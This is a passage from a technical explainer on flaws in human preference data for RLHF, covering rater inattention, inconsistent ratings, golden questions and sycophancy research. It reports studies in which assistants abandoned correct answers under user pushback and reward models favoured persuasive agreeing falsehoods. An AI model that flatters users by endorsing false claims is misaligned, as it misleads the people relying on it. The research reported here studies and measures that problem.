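and so $x = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $y = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$. The reward model ranks B first, although A is the best output and a majority preferred it to B. The log-odds around the loop miss zero by 5ε, and the fit spreads this error evenly, shifting each of the three differences by 5/3 ε. That is a minor correction to B's large lead over C, but it is more than enough to reverse A's small lead over B.

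Xing reports that the reversal also occurs at a larger value, ε = 0.4, where raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. Solving the exact equations gives A a score of 0.98 and B a score of 1.11, so the model predicts that A beats B only 47% of the time.

The result also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would give more weight to that pair and rank A first. So the same raters, with the same habits, can lead a reward model to different rankings depending on which outputs the developers pair.

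### Why more labels do not help

The calculation already assumes unlimited labels, so collecting more can't correct the order. A more flexible model wouldn't help either, because the labels fit too many explanations. If defaults are possible, the choices are consistent with any true values. For example, C could be the best output if the default against it is strong enough. If there are no defaults, the majorities reveal the order in this example, but not the sizes of the differences. Values of 100, 1 and 0 fit the choices exactly as well as 2, 1 and 0 if each pair that includes A has a smaller multiplier. A trainer needs information from outside the labels to choose between these explanations.

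Even when a trainer knows the multiplier and there is no default, inattention is expensive. Suppose the true gap is either δ in favour of the first output or δ in favour of the second, and the trainer wants to know which. When $a\delta$ is small, raters choose the better output with a probability of about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{a\delta}{4}$. The random error in the observed share of votes after $n$ labels is about $\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$. The excess over one half is as large as this error only when

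$$n \approx \frac{4}{a^2\delta^2}$$

Xing proves a bound of the same form that holds for every method of analysing the labels. To have at most a 5% chance of naming the wrong output, a trainer needs at least $3.24/(a^2\delta^2)$ labels. With a gap of 2.2, as in the import job, that means at least 67 labels at $a = 0.1$ and about 6,700 at $a = 0.01$. At $a = 0$ every label is a coin flip, so no number of labels is enough.

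Attention is valuable because the information in each label grows with the square of the rater's multiplier. If raters who took twice as long had twice the multiplier, each of their labels would carry four times as much information. The same money would buy half as many labels, but together they would carry twice as much information. Whether attention grows in proportion to time would have to be measured, and the answer probably varies from task to task.

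The bound also affects which pairs developers choose to label. When raters split evenly because they can't see the difference, extra labels add almost no information. Bradley-Terry treats labels on evenly split pairs as the most informative, so developers who rely on it would collect more of them.

### Loops in the Arena votes

If attention is uneven on Chatbot Arena, the log-odds around a loop of models should tend not to sum to zero. Xing tested this on a public set of 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept the largest group of models connected by pairs with at least 100 votes each. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Giving each model a score takes only 31 free numbers, because the zero point is arbitrary, so the 74 log-odds can deviate from the scores in 43 independent ways.

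Xing fitted the best scores and found that they could not reproduce 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds (the cyclic share). Some conflict arises by chance even if a perfect set of scores exists, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted scores, with the same number of votes for each pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was as high as in the real votes in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008).

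The excess is small. Using scores instead of the actual log-odds loses 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for chance. No particular trio of models stands out. The result also depends on how ties are treated. Counting a tie as half a win for each side weakens the evidence to p = 0.06, and the evidence disappears when the analysis also includes pairs with fewer votes. Xing attributes this to many uninformative labels diluting the effect. But a voter who overlooks a difference may well declare a tie, so it is hard to justify leaving ties out of a test of attention.

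The test also can't detect the kind of bias LMSYS found. If one model always writes longer answers and gains the same bonus against every opponent, the bonus raises that model's score, and every loop still sums to zero.

### Other reasons for loops

Loops can also appear when every voter is attentive and consistent, because the data combine people with different tastes. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, recall a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a loop.

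Pooling different requests can also produce cycles. One model may win most coding requests and lose most requests for poetry, and the mix of requests can differ between pairs of models. Xing acknowledges that pooling requests and voters could explain the cyclic share. The Arena result is therefore good evidence that no single set of scores fits these votes exactly, but only weak evidence that uneven attention is the reason. Separating the explanations would require many votes from the same people. Arena reports that an early release contained about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses, an average of fewer than three per address.

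Pooling can also give a misleading result without any loop. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B by 1, and the other 30% prefer B by 4. On average, raters prefer B by 0.5. But the first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second group almost never does, so A gets about 52% of the votes. A Bradley-Terry model ranks A slightly higher because every vote counts the same, however much the rater cares. Whether B ought to win is a moral question as well as a statistical one, since many people think votes should count equally.

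Some researchers respond to loops by abandoning scores. Xing cites methods that learn the probability that people prefer one output to another, then look for a policy whose outputs are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. These methods can represent a loop accurately, which is an advantage if the loop reflects real disagreement between people, but they also preserve loops that reflect what raters overlooked.

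### What response times and gaze add

Xing's second test uses published data from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars on a screen, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The true difference between the bars is known because the experimenters set the angles. It ranges from 0 for a tie to 3 for the easiest comparisons. The experimenters also recorded how long each choice took and where the person looked.

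Participants' sensitivity to the gap, which plays the role of the multiplier, varied sixfold, from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of 1, the least sensitive person would choose the right bar about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. In preference data, different raters usually label different pairs, so differences between raters become differences between pairs, and these produce loops.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but almost none (0.0001 bits) about the size of the gap. The response time for one comparison was a weak clue to the size, carrying 0.035 bits. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

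When the gap was the same, looking at one bar for a second longer than at the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as for one step in the gap. This doesn't prove that looking causes choosing, because people may look longer at the bar they have already begun to favour.

Judging angles for two seconds is also very different from judging two essays. Participants in the experiment had no confident closing message to rely on, and the relevant difference was always visible.

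### Learning from response times

The usual explanation for the link between time and strength is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person's evidence starts at zero and moves randomly up and down, with an average speed, or drift, of $v$ towards the better option. When the evidence reaches an upper or lower barrier, the person chooses. If $v$ is the difference in reward and the barriers are at +1 and −1, then

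$$P(\text{first option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2v}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{\tanh v}{v}$$

The first formula is Bradley-Terry on a different scale. The second adds information mainly when preferences are strong. As $v$ goes from 2 to 3, the chance of choosing the better option rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%, which takes many labels to detect. The average time falls from 0.48 to 0.33, which is much easier to detect. If a choice of the first option counts as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals $v$.

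Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, turn this ratio into a way of training reward models. A simple version would estimate the average time for each pair and then fit the reward to the choices, but any mistake in the estimated times would carry over into the reward. Their loss corrects for this:

$$\left(Y - (T - \hat t)\,\hat r_0 - r\,\hat t\right)^2$$

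$Y$ is the choice, $T$ the recorded time, $\hat t$ the estimated average time, $\hat r_0$ a rough first estimate of the reward difference and $r$ the estimate that training improves. The estimated time enters the formula only through $\hat t\,(\hat r_0 - r)$. When the rough estimate is close to the final one, $\hat r_0 - r$ is near zero, so a mistake in $\hat t$ has little effect. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward functions, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when training uses choices alone, and much more slowly when it also uses response times. Their method also did better in a test on pairs of AI-generated images, but the choices and times were simulated from the drift-diffusion model itself, so the test can't show whether people behave that way.

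Echenique and colleagues use response times to handle raters with different tastes. In the earlier example, the 30% who strongly prefer B choose quickly, and the 70% who mildly prefer A take longer. Weighting each vote according to its response time can recover the average preference, even if every rater is anonymous and votes only once. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly shows that a model can't in general adapt to new raters from a few choices alone, but in theory can if it also has their response times.

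Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The estimate pointed in almost the same direction as the participants' average preference, with a similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. Choices alone reached 0.993 to 0.994, which left little room for improvement. The method assumes that all raters are equally cautious, meaning that they have the same barriers in the model. If they don't, a hasty person's quick vote looks like a strong preference.

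None of this solves the problem of hidden differences. Xing suggests that response times could separate a near tie from a large gap that the rater failed to detect. But if inattention slows the drift from $\Delta$ to $a\Delta$, both the choices and the times depend only on the product. A small difference that is easy to see can then produce the same slow, nearly even choices as a large one that is hard to see. A rater who judges by the closing message may even choose the wrong output quickly, and the method would record a strong preference for it.

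The one test on real judgements of text is discouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to predict larger differences for the comparisons that a rater made faster. It compares times only within groups, such as the choices of one rater, so that slow readers don't distort the result. With simulated response times, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. But on MultiPref, a dataset labelled by 227 crowdworkers, response times were not a useful signal. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this is because the workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which added time unrelated to the strength of the preference.

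Agreement between raters worked better as a measure of preference strength than their own reports of how strongly they felt. Each MultiPref comparison has four labels, and treating unanimous choices as stronger preferences raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 3.0 points. Using those reports raised it by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance. But relying on agreement would treat a mistake that all four raters share as an especially strong preference.

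## Raters who contradict themselves in two preference datasets

Methods that correct for inattention assume that a rater who paid attention would have a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that this is often untrue. People asked to rate something will usually rate it, even if they have no opinion about it.

### Four kinds of answer

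The idea comes from research on opinion polls. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers were often only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote in 1995 about constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, someone may choose A over B but give B the higher score when rating both on a scale. People also choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference carries some information about what the person values, but a different wording could have produced a different answer.

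Ghafouri and colleagues add two more kinds, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences. A measurement artefact comes from the rating procedure, for instance when a rater misreads the task, or when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Raters who differ in this way can each be perfectly consistent, so asking the same question twice won't reveal the problem. A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded, and should predict what the person does.

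They recommend dropping non-attitudes, asking better questions where preferences are constructed, fixing the procedure that causes artefacts, and training on the rest. They accept that raters often have stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They worry mainly about value judgements, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

### The same reply with two scores

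The first dataset is PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models about topics of their own choice. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones.

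Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. Of the 683 pairs they found, 136 (20%) were inconsistent.

They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This fits better with the 55% rate in their appendix, from a robustness check on about 44,000 pairs. A participant's opening message got up to four replies from different models, which makes six pairs of replies to the same message, or up to about 48,000 pairs across PRISM's 8,011 conversations. The 20% figure is safer, because the size of the larger count suggests that it required only the messages to match. If so, many of its "inconsistencies" are simply people liking one model's reply better than another's.

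Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the message, reply and model were identical, to rule out differences in content. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 of the pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

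The classification is weak evidence of what raters were thinking. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about it, which helps explain why all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries ended up in that category. The other seven non-attitudes were about factual questions. None of the four value-laden cases was a non-attitude, although value judgements are where Ghafouri and colleagues see the greatest danger. They also selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

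Kirk and colleagues had not planned these repeats as a test, and a reply's score can depend on what else is on the screen. A plain greeting may seem fine alone but dull next to a livelier one. RLHF usually trains on which reply the rater preferred rather than on its score, and someone who scores a reply 87 once and 54 another time may still prefer it to the same alternatives both times. Kirk and colleagues warn that a numerical scale adds noise within a person's ratings because it is more demanding than ranking.

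PRISM contains other evidence that preferences depend on context. Before the conversations, participants rated how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular replies. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain this, so the weak correlation does not clearly show that people made up their reasons on the spot.

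### Similar requests with different harm scores

The second dataset contains judgements of requests instead of replies. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to score 150 requests from 0 to 100 by how harmful it would be for an AI to answer them helpfully. The requests ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, with most in between. The median rater took 65 minutes, or at most 26 seconds per request.

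No request appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar requests. They counted 36% of the 673 pairs of ratings as inconsistent, again using a 15-point gap. But they considered only three of the seven pairs of requests equivalent, and in each of the other four they thought one request was more harmful. About 106 of the 240 pairs of ratings they counted as inconsistent came from raters who gave the more harmful request a clearly higher score, as they should have by the researchers' own classification.

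The equivalent requests provide a cleaner test.

| Equivalent requests about | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters with scores over 30 points apart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| the education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

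Individual raters were about as inconsistent on the security requests as on the reactor requests. On the security requests, the differences went both ways and nearly cancelled out, so the average of many raters would hardly depend on the wording. But on the reactor requests, one wording lowered the average by 15 points, and adding raters would not have fixed this.

The second reactor request was about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which may sound less alarming to someone who knows nothing about reactors. If so, the raters had a stable view about dangerous requests but didn't recognise this one as dangerous. The claim that the requests are equivalent also rests on one researcher's judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues ran their own survey with reworded items, but it had only 15 participants, so it adds little.

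### What filtering removes

In their best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moved the average score by more than 13 points, but their appendix supports only smaller figures for both.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters, split at the median level of inconsistency, gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

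To test majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 requests. Together these make 28 changes, or 18.7% of 150, which may be where the headline figure came from. Some verdicts would also change by chance when opinion is evenly divided, and the researchers don't report how many would change with a random half of the raters.

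The measure of inconsistency raises a larger problem. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes and calculated, for each rater and theme,

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of the same number of that rater's scores, picked at random}}$$

They take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. But the requests within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose five requests about guns range from how to buy one legally to how to smuggle them. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another scores them 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95. If random groups of either rater's scores have an average variance of 800, the first rater's ratio is 1 and the second's is about 0.01. The filter would drop the first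 rater, who distinguishes between the requests, and keep the second, who reacts to the topic.

This could also explain the direction of the result. Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score, and concluded that unstable raters are more permissive. But people who score nearly everything in a sensitive theme as harmful will have a high average and a low inconsistency ratio. The filter may therefore have selected stricter raters rather than more reliable ones.

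Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the suggestion that their filter removes a particular kind of person by saying that age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency. This suggests that the filter doesn't remove an obvious demographic group. It may still remove people with a particular view of harm, because such traits only weakly predict views too. In Li and colleagues' analysis, raters' traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm scores.

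PluriHarms also provides evidence that raters' differences are partly real. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 requests, it predicted that person's scores for the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. With all raters' average scores instead, the error was 25 points. If the scores were mostly noise, a person's earlier scores would not have helped. Some of the gain could come from people using the scale differently, for example by avoiding the high end.

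A better filter would have each person rate some items twice, so that someone with an unusual but stable opinion would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this for new datasets, with 5% to 8% of items repeated and at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Someone whose views depend on context could still fail if the context had changed. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether any such filtering would produce better reward models.

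### When variable choices are still useful

Economists often describe variable choices with a random-utility model, in which the value a person places on each option varies from moment to moment and the person picks whichever option they value more at the time. Bradley-Terry is one such model. Under it, a rater who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, equal to a reward gap of 1.1, and we don't need to assume a fixed preference behind the choices.

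Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that the model can't distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from a choice based on something irrelevant, such as wording or answer order.

Non-attitudes do limited harm in comparisons if raters without an opinion choose at random, since random choices shrink the reward gap but don't reverse it. Choices that depend on something irrelevant are more harmful. Suppose raters pick A 75% of the time when it appears on the left and 25% when it appears on the right. A trainer who always put A on the left would infer a preference that doesn't exist. Randomising the order would fix this, but the effects of wording are harder to fix because most requests have only one wording.

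It therefore matters more whether a rater's choice follows something the trainer wants the model to learn than whether the rater had a preference before being asked. The reactor requests are the most worrying result because changing the wording shifted the average.

### Planted questions and pay

Some inconsistency is probably just carelessness. A common check is to mix in planted questions, also called golden questions, with answers the company already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study how to tie pay to them. In one of their models, a rater labels a share $\theta$ of comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest, so the chance of a correct answer is

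$$\theta p + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a careful rater gets the question right. The company can't see $\theta$. It estimates it from the planted questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a good planted question has a nearly certain answer and looks like an ordinary question. To see why certainty matters, suppose a rater needs eight correct answers out of ten to earn the bonus. A careless rater who always guesses passes 5% of the time. Careful raters pass 99% of the time if they have a 95% chance of getting each question right. If that chance is only 60%, as on a contested comparison, they pass 17% of the time, so the bonus does little to reward effort.

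The planted questions also have to look ordinary, so that raters can't make an effort only on those questions. In an experiment on the crowdworking site Prolific, planted comparisons revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to select a particular answer. But because raters can adjust their effort to the test, adding more planted questions helps much less than it would in ordinary statistical testing. In Liu and colleagues' model, the benefit follows a rate of $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for $n$ questions, instead of an exponential one.

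Planted questions are good at catching people who click at random but worse at catching a bias that most raters share, because the bias usually makes no difference when the answer is nearly certain. The answer key can also contain the bias. Liu and colleagues use a reward model to help choose the questions, and if that model had learned to favour long answers, a company could end up paying raters to favour them too. A company could avoid this by planting pairs in which an expert has found a hidden fault in the more appealing answer, as in the import job, but raters would need enough time to find the fault.

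Ghafouri and colleagues say that carelessness doesn't fully explain their results, because inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They give no figures with this claim. Even if they did, passing an occasional check wouldn't show that a rater paid attention to every item.

### Strain that many raters share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained stress or distress could change what raters prefer, a bias that these checks would probably miss. For example, raters who read many messages about abuse or suicide might come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over replies that move on to advice.

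If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by $\delta$, the chance across all labels rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53–47, and the comforting reply gains 0.12 in reward. After training at β = 25, as in the experiments on answer length, a policy that produced the comforting reply half the time would produce it about 95% of the time.

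More labels would not remove the shift, even if the raters worked independently. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and upsetting material may also make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

These values are all illustrative, and this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, but acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who compare model outputs. Nobody has measured how strongly such raters' errors are correlated.

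They propose auditing public models. If strain affected training, they expect comforting language to be concentrated in replies to distressed users, while ordinary training for a warm tone would make it more common in all replies. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because a developer who told raters to reward comfort in a crisis could produce the same pattern. A more direct test would track whether individual raters' preferences change as they read more distressing material, but that requires records that companies keep private.

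These studies also provide little direct evidence on ordinary fatigue, instructions or order. In the experiments on training raters, rewording the question changed people's choices between clips, but only in some settings. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether the order of answers matters, but did not test this in PRISM or PluriHarms. Li and colleagues showed each person the requests in a different random order, which keeps fatigue from affecting the same requests for everyone, but a tired rater could still score a request differently at the end of the hour than at the start. Repeating a few requests early and late in a session would measure that directly.

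## Agreement with the user in three preference datasets

Several groups have used published data to test whether raters reward a model for agreeing with the user. This suspicion is broader than the idea that strained raters favour comforting replies, which is a guess. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) first asked five assistants factual questions and replied to their answers, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%, and the changes went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the paper then examined that feedback.

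### What the labels reward

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature $\phi_i$ was 1 if it favoured answer A, −1 if it favoured B and 0 if neither. They then used regression to fit a weight $\alpha_i$ for each feature in a Bradley-Terry model, with $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$ as the difference in reward. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did on the same data.

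With everything else equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful responses. A six-point advantage corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, about the same as the WebGPT raters' slight preference for longer answers.

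The regression gives agreement one weight for all requests, so it doesn't show whether raters rewarded agreement with users who were wrong. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user mentions being vegetarian, an answer with vegetarian recipes agrees better, and a rater is right to choose it. Cases like that could account for much of the weight. Including truthfulness as a separate feature helps, but many requests don't involve a factual claim.

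### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

To test this more directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, from "climate change is a hoax" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave that each was true. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer agreed with the user, a second corrected the user in one sentence, and a third explained why the user was wrong.

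Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because a bare correction isn't a very helpful answer. The reward model usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

The researchers also had five crowdworkers compare each agreeing answer with the explained correction. The crowdworkers mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access, so they could only judge the answers by how convincing they were. The agreeing answers were unusually convincing because Sharma and colleagues had generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The test measures how well people resist a very persuasive falsehood, but gives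 little evidence of how often they would encounter one in ordinary rating work.

Optimizing against the reward model had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues had Claude 2's reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. The picked answers were less likely to follow a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But as Claude 2 itself went through reinforcement learning, it repeated users' mistakes about a poem's author more often, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user had said they liked it.

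When the reward model's input began with a short exchange in which a user asked for honest answers, the same model picked answers that were less sycophantic at every N. It could apparently distinguish many of the more truthful answers but did not score them highly enough by default.

### When optimisation raises agreement

Mixed results are what Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, would lead us to expect. They work out when optimisation makes a model agree more. Take a request that contains a false claim, and let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the claim and 0 if it corrects it. Using the exact solution for the trained policy from earlier, they show that the rate of agreement changes by

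$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\left(A,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

If the agreeing answers from the starting policy have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than the correcting ones, the covariance is positive and training raises agreement. If the correcting answers have the higher average, training lowers agreement.

It is easier to calculate with shares. Suppose a share $p$ of the starting policy's answers agree, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among the agreeing and the correcting answers. After training, the share that agree is

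$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose 30% of answers agree with a false claim and the rest correct it. Agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0.5, and β is 2. Then $m_1 = e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $m_0 = e^1 \approx 2.72$. The agreeing answers get a weight of 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 and the correcting answers get 0.7 × 2.72 = 1.90, so the share that agree rises from 30% to 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90), or about 54%.

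The final level of agreement depends heavily on the starting share. If only 1% of the answers had agreed at first, the same rewards would have raised agreement to just 2.7%, because the reward model would have had few agreeing answers to amplify.

In this example all agreeing answers have the same reward. When rewards vary, a few very high ones can determine whether agreement rises. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are clumsy and have a reward of 0, while 10% are persuasive and have a reward of 2. Their average is 0.2, below the 0.5 for corrections. At β = 0.5, agreement falls from 30% to 28%. At β = 1 it is back to about 30%, and at β = 3 it reaches 80%, nearly all of it persuasive. A developer who tested only weak optimisation, such as β = 0.5, would miss this rise and conclude that the reward model was safe.

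### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that they choose the agreeing answer. The gap of 0.5 in the example would come from raters who choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time.

The reward here depends on average log-odds rather than the number of wins, so raters can prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward that favours correction. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because it is dangerous. The average log-odds of agreement winning are then −0.09. Clear labels on the worst cases can therefore outweigh a mild bias towards agreement in the rest.

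Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in existing reward models. They took questions from Sharma and colleagues' collection and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each resulting prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts and favoured the corrections on the majority.

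The researchers also split the prompts by the direction of this tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts tilted towards agreement, and less often on the others. This confirms that the tilt predicts the direction of the change, which is unsurprising because the researchers used the same kind of score to measure the tilt and to pick the answers.

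A related model agreed with users more often overall after full reinforcement learning, even though most prompts tilted against agreement. Either agreement rose more on the prompts that tilted toward it than it fell on the others, or something else in the training raised it.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false claim:

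$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example this gives ½ ln(7.39 / 2.72) = 0.5. Agreement then gets a reward of 0.5, the same as correction, and its share stays at 30%. They prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so the rest of the training keeps as much of its effect as possible. The penalty is meant only to stop training from increasing agreement, so it does not reduce the original 30%.

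The penalty applies only where the user's claim is false, so the trainer needs to know which claims are false and needs a detector for answers that endorse them. Shapira and colleagues point out that endorsement is often implicit, for instance in what an answer leaves out, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so they suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false claims, which holds agreement steady on average but not necessarily on each prompt.

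They did not train a model with the penalty. They report that Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting an agreement score reduces sycophancy when a reward model picks the best of N answers. Nobody has yet shown that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### Agreement with users who are right

Penalizing all agreement would punish a model for agreeing with users when they are right. Any attempt to infer sycophancy from preference data has the same problem, as the vegetarian recipes showed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tries to distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user's claim.

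An AI grader read each conversation, picked out the user's claims and sorted them into seven categories, including valid, invalid, contested, unsupported and unverifiable. It then rated how each answer treated the claims, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit endorsement. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. On 299 test answers, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, the grader had flagged an answer that the majority thought was fine.

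The researchers ran it on up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, the Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment. Community Alignment is a newer dataset in which people from five countries chose among four answers. The researchers split the four answers into pairs.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Net |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
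| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The net figures depend heavily on ties. Without ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. So the difference between the net figures for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena comes from how often their answers differed.

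Much of this preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the simple story in which people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. A selection of their results shows the pattern and its exceptions:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
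| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
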